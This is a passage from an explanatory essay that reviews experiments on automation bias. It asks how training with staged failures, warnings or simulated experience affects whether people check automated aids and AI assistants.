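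How the practice worked is less clear. Students who had seen misses during practice checked the system about a third more often while the aid was silent, which is probably how they caught later misses. But students who noticed the first real miss had not clearly been checking more than those who did not notice it. That comparison may have involved too few people to show a difference.

### The lesson did not carry over

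About 74% of the students followed the aid's false diagnosis at the end, with almost no difference between the groups. That diagnosis came on the next fault after the second miss, so all the students had already worked through two recent failures.

The students had some reason for this. By then, those who had seen misses in practice had also seen 19 diagnoses, all correct, and the others had seen 21 correct ones. For diagnoses, both groups were like a user who has asked an AI twenty questions and noticed no mistakes. Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable for people to distinguish between an aid's functions in this way, but it also means that experiencing one weakness doesn't prepare people for another.

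They also describe an earlier experiment in the same laboratory that was nearly the reverse, with false diagnoses as the practice failures. Students who had experienced these failures went on to check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that it might fail. But an exploratory analysis found that they didn't check the system more while the aid was silent.

Only about 21% of students followed a false diagnosis in what appears to be the same earlier experiment. Training alone can't explain the difference between 21% and 74%, because half of the students in the earlier experiment had no such training. Even if none of the trained students followed the false diagnosis, only about 42% of the untrained ones did, assuming the two groups were equal in size. That is still far below 74%, so the experiments must have differed in some other way, or chance played a large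 part.

A chatbot that leaves a necessary step out of a plan fails like the aid that stays silent, because nothing prompts the user to look for a problem. A chatbot that states something false fails more like the aid that gives a wrong diagnosis. If people learn equally narrow lessons from AI failures, a tutorial on invented citations would get them to check citations but not to look for missing steps. The tutorial would also go out of date when an update changed the kinds of mistakes the system makes. Both predictions are inferences from a small experiment with a different kind of machine.

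### How long does one failure help?

A larger experiment tested how one early failure affects people after a long run of good results. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 88 engineering students use a newer version of the same simulation. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already reported this experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

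The researchers told all the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses. For half of the students, the session began with a false diagnosis. Everyone then saw either 5 correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, followed by a false one.

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Followed the final false diagnosis, with no earlier failure | Followed it after an earlier failure |
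|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Altogether, 9 of the 44 students who had not experienced an earlier failure followed the false diagnosis (20%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had (5%). The evidence for a benefit is reasonable, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from about 2 to 30 percentage points. The early and final failures were of the same kind, so the result doesn't conflict with the earlier finding that people learn mainly about the kind of failure they experienced.

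The researchers had expected a long run of correct diagnoses to make students careless, but 6 students followed the false diagnosis after a short run and 5 did so after a long one. Although these numbers are too small to rule out an effect, they don't support the idea that two hours of correct diagnoses makes an earlier warning ineffective.

The early failure affected trust and checking differently. Students' reported trust fell sharply after it, then recovered slowly as the aid kept working, but never reached the level of students who had seen no failure. Their checking stayed high for the full two hours: they looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% in the group without an early failure. A trainer who measured only trust might have wrongly concluded that the lesson was wearing off.

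This persistence is contrary to what we would expect from the gambling experiments. By the end of the session, the early failure was one case among 21. If people decided by recalling a few past cases, as in Roth and colleagues' model, more than three-quarters of their samples would not have included the failure, and they would have skipped most checks.

There are good reasons why they didn't. The researchers had told the students to check, each check took only a few clicks, and the students earned €70 for completing the study, so they had little to gain by skipping checks. Even the students who had seen no failure looked at more than 90% of the readings. A busy employee who loses a minute on every check might forget the lesson much sooner. Manzey and colleagues also point out that such effects usually develop over months or years in real workplaces, but their longest test lasted two hours.

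### Checking without noticing

Training that persuades people to check may still fail if they check inattentively. Of the 11 students who followed the final false diagnosis, 6 had skipped some of the readings they needed. The other 5 had looked at all of them, and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis. When the researchers stopped the simulation and questioned these 5, 4 of them couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Only one student followed the diagnosis knowing that the readings contradicted it, and that student couldn't give a clear reason.

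Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". They first suspected it in an earlier experiment with 56 students, in which 11 of the 18 people who followed a false diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings. People who caught the false diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading, while people who missed it kept to their normal pace.

For AI users, the equivalent might be opening a cited source, seeing that it exists and closing it again. In the earlier checking example, a check that finds only a share s of the errors saves an average of:

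40 × 0.05 × s = 2s minutes

Checking therefore saves time only if it finds more than half of the errors. Someone who checks every answer but finds only 40% of the errors spends 1 minute per answer to save 0.8 minutes. So practice should probably make trainees find the mistake themselves instead of just showing them that the system made one. None of these experiments compared the two methods.

### "Cannot be prevented by training or instructions"

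Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), appears to reject all of this. It concludes that automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of carefully weighing the available information, affects both beginners and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It also concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. But Manzey worked on both the review and the training experiments, and the 2008 results were already available, so the review probably doesn't flatly contradict the experiments.

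Most of the conflict disappears if "prevented" means "eliminated", because exposure to failures reduced errors in the experiments without eliminating them. Two of 11 students who had encountered misses during practice still overlooked each real one, and some students who had encountered a false diagnosis still followed the next. "Simple practice" also differs from exposure to failures, because people who practice with an aid that always works never see it fail. But if the review means that training makes no difference, the 2008 and 2012 results are evidence against it.

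The evidence on instructions is more mixed. Eighty percent of the warned students overlooked the first miss, which supports the review's view. So does the experiment in which a prominent "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning had no significant effect on medical students. But Vicente and Matute's students followed fewer of a diagnostic AI's wrong recommendations if they had read its error rate, at least in part of the task.

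The difference may be due to how busy people were. The review finds that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. The students in the life-support simulation had side tasks, and they had to keep watching a system that seemed to be working to notice a miss. Vicente and Matute's students had only a tissue sample and a recommendation to look at, so a warning may have been enough to make them look closely. People who use AI in the middle of other work may be more like the students in the simulation.

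### Staged errors with AI assistants

Recent experiments with AI assistants offer only indirect evidence on training. In the most relevant one, Jones and colleagues had an AI argue for the wrong answer to four questions in a row. Students who learned the correct answers became harder to mislead on a fifth question, but the others did not.

Showing people bad answers is therefore unlikely to help unless they also learn that the answers are bad. The spacecraft students had that advantage too, because the experimenter gave them feedback on the faults they had recorded.

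The experiment provides little evidence about how well such training would work in practice. Few people would want to use an AI that had just been wrong four times out of four. The final question came immediately afterwards, so the result can't show how long the caution lasts. The AI was also always wrong on that question, so it is unclear whether the students learned to recognize bad arguments or became reluctant to accept any of its advice, including good advice.

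That second possibility is a real risk of showing people failures. Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail from the start followed its advice less, and note that a bad first impression can also make people too reluctant to use it. A trainer who wants a vivid example will be tempted to pick a strange error, which may be the kind most likely to put people off, as it was for the parents who tried a chatbot.

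In the 2008 experiment, every participant received a warning, but only half encountered staged errors. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this design with an AI assistant. No one seems to have brought trained users back weeks later, either, to see whether they still checked the assistant's answers.

### Simulating experience at the true rate

People can learn what a mistake looks like from staged failures. Simulated experience is another method, meant to teach them how often to expect mistakes. A computer generates outcomes one at a time using the true probabilities, so a person can see in a few minutes a run of outcomes that might otherwise take months to observe.

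In *Sequentially simulated outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2011) gave people seven well-known probability problems to answer with and without a simulator. Even people with little knowledge of statistics gave accurate answers after watching simulated outcomes. Hogarth and Soyer argue that experience is the better guide when it is representative and the description is hard to understand.

Some descriptions of AI accuracy are hard to understand, such as the "hallucination rate" that is calculated without counting correct answers. Users who saw a random sample of graded answers from the same test would be less likely to misjudge how accurate the AI was on it. But they would still only learn about its accuracy on the test's questions, which may be much harder than their own.

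In *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays on One's Investment Risk Appetite*, Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013) used simulated experience to explain investment risk. People divided money between a risky fund and a risk-free one. Some read numbers, some sampled possible returns, some saw a graph, and some used a "risk tool" that combined these formats. Those who sampled or used the tool put more money into the risky fund, thought a loss was less likely, and were no more dissatisfied with their returns.

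Simulated experience made people bolder, which could be an improvement if the people who read numbers were too afraid of a loss. But training with failures is supposed to make people more careful. A simulator that showed an AI getting 99 out of 100 answers right might lead users to check less. That would be correct in the checking example, where checking isn't worthwhile at a 1% error rate, but it could be a serious mistake for an AI used in medicine, where one error can do far more damage.

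### How many failures should training show?

If a trainer picks answers at random, most trainees in a short session will see no errors, just as most new users do.

The trainer can avoid this by choosing which answers trainees see. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, a set of 20 answers with exactly one error lets every trainee see a failure and still reflects the true rate. Training takes longer when errors are rarer, since a 1% error rate requires a set of 100 answers.

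It takes longer still if people need to see each kind of failure. Suppose a system has a 5% error rate, split equally among four kinds of error. A set of examples that shows one error of each kind and keeps the true error rate needs 80 answers. If each trainee saw 80 answers picked at random instead, only about 16% of trainees would see all four kinds. Few people would sit through 80 examples before using a chatbot, and those who did might stop paying attention.

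The alternative is to show the four errors among ten answers, which suggests an error rate of 40%. If the true rate is 5%, this may do little harm to the trainee's decisions about checking, because they should check everything in either case. It could do much more harm to their decision about whether to use the system at all. Someone who gets 10% of such answers wrong would do better to rely on the AI than on their own judgment, but would reject an AI they thought was wrong 40% of the time.

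The damage from an exaggerated failure rate also depends on whether trainees keep using the system. Those who keep using it and check every answer can correct their estimate, but those who give up on it can't. Training with extra failures therefore seems safer for a tool that people have to use at work than for one they can abandon.

Stating the true rate beside the examples is an obvious remedy, but it may be too weak. With the weights that Shlomi's students gave to experience and description, someone who saw errors in 40% of the examples and read that the true rate was 5% would estimate:

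0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 5% = 26%

This is still more than five times the true rate. The trainer would also have to explain that the examples were chosen to show mistakes and don't reflect how common mistakes are. People might then give the examples less weight when judging the error rate, but Shlomi's experiment didn't test samples that people knew to be unrepresentative.

Some evidence supports combining descriptions with experience, but no one has tested whether people can learn to recognize failures from an exaggerated number of examples while taking the error rate from a written figure. In the 2008 experiment, a warning with two staged failures worked better than a warning alone, but participants weren't given a written error rate. The aid also failed about as often in practice (2 of 10 faults) as in the test (3 of 14). Chen and colleagues recommend giving users of a reliable phishing detector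 both its accuracy and feedback, but their feedback came during the task and showed the detector's actual errors. The investment tool combined numbers with simulated outcomes, but it showed those outcomes at their true frequencies.
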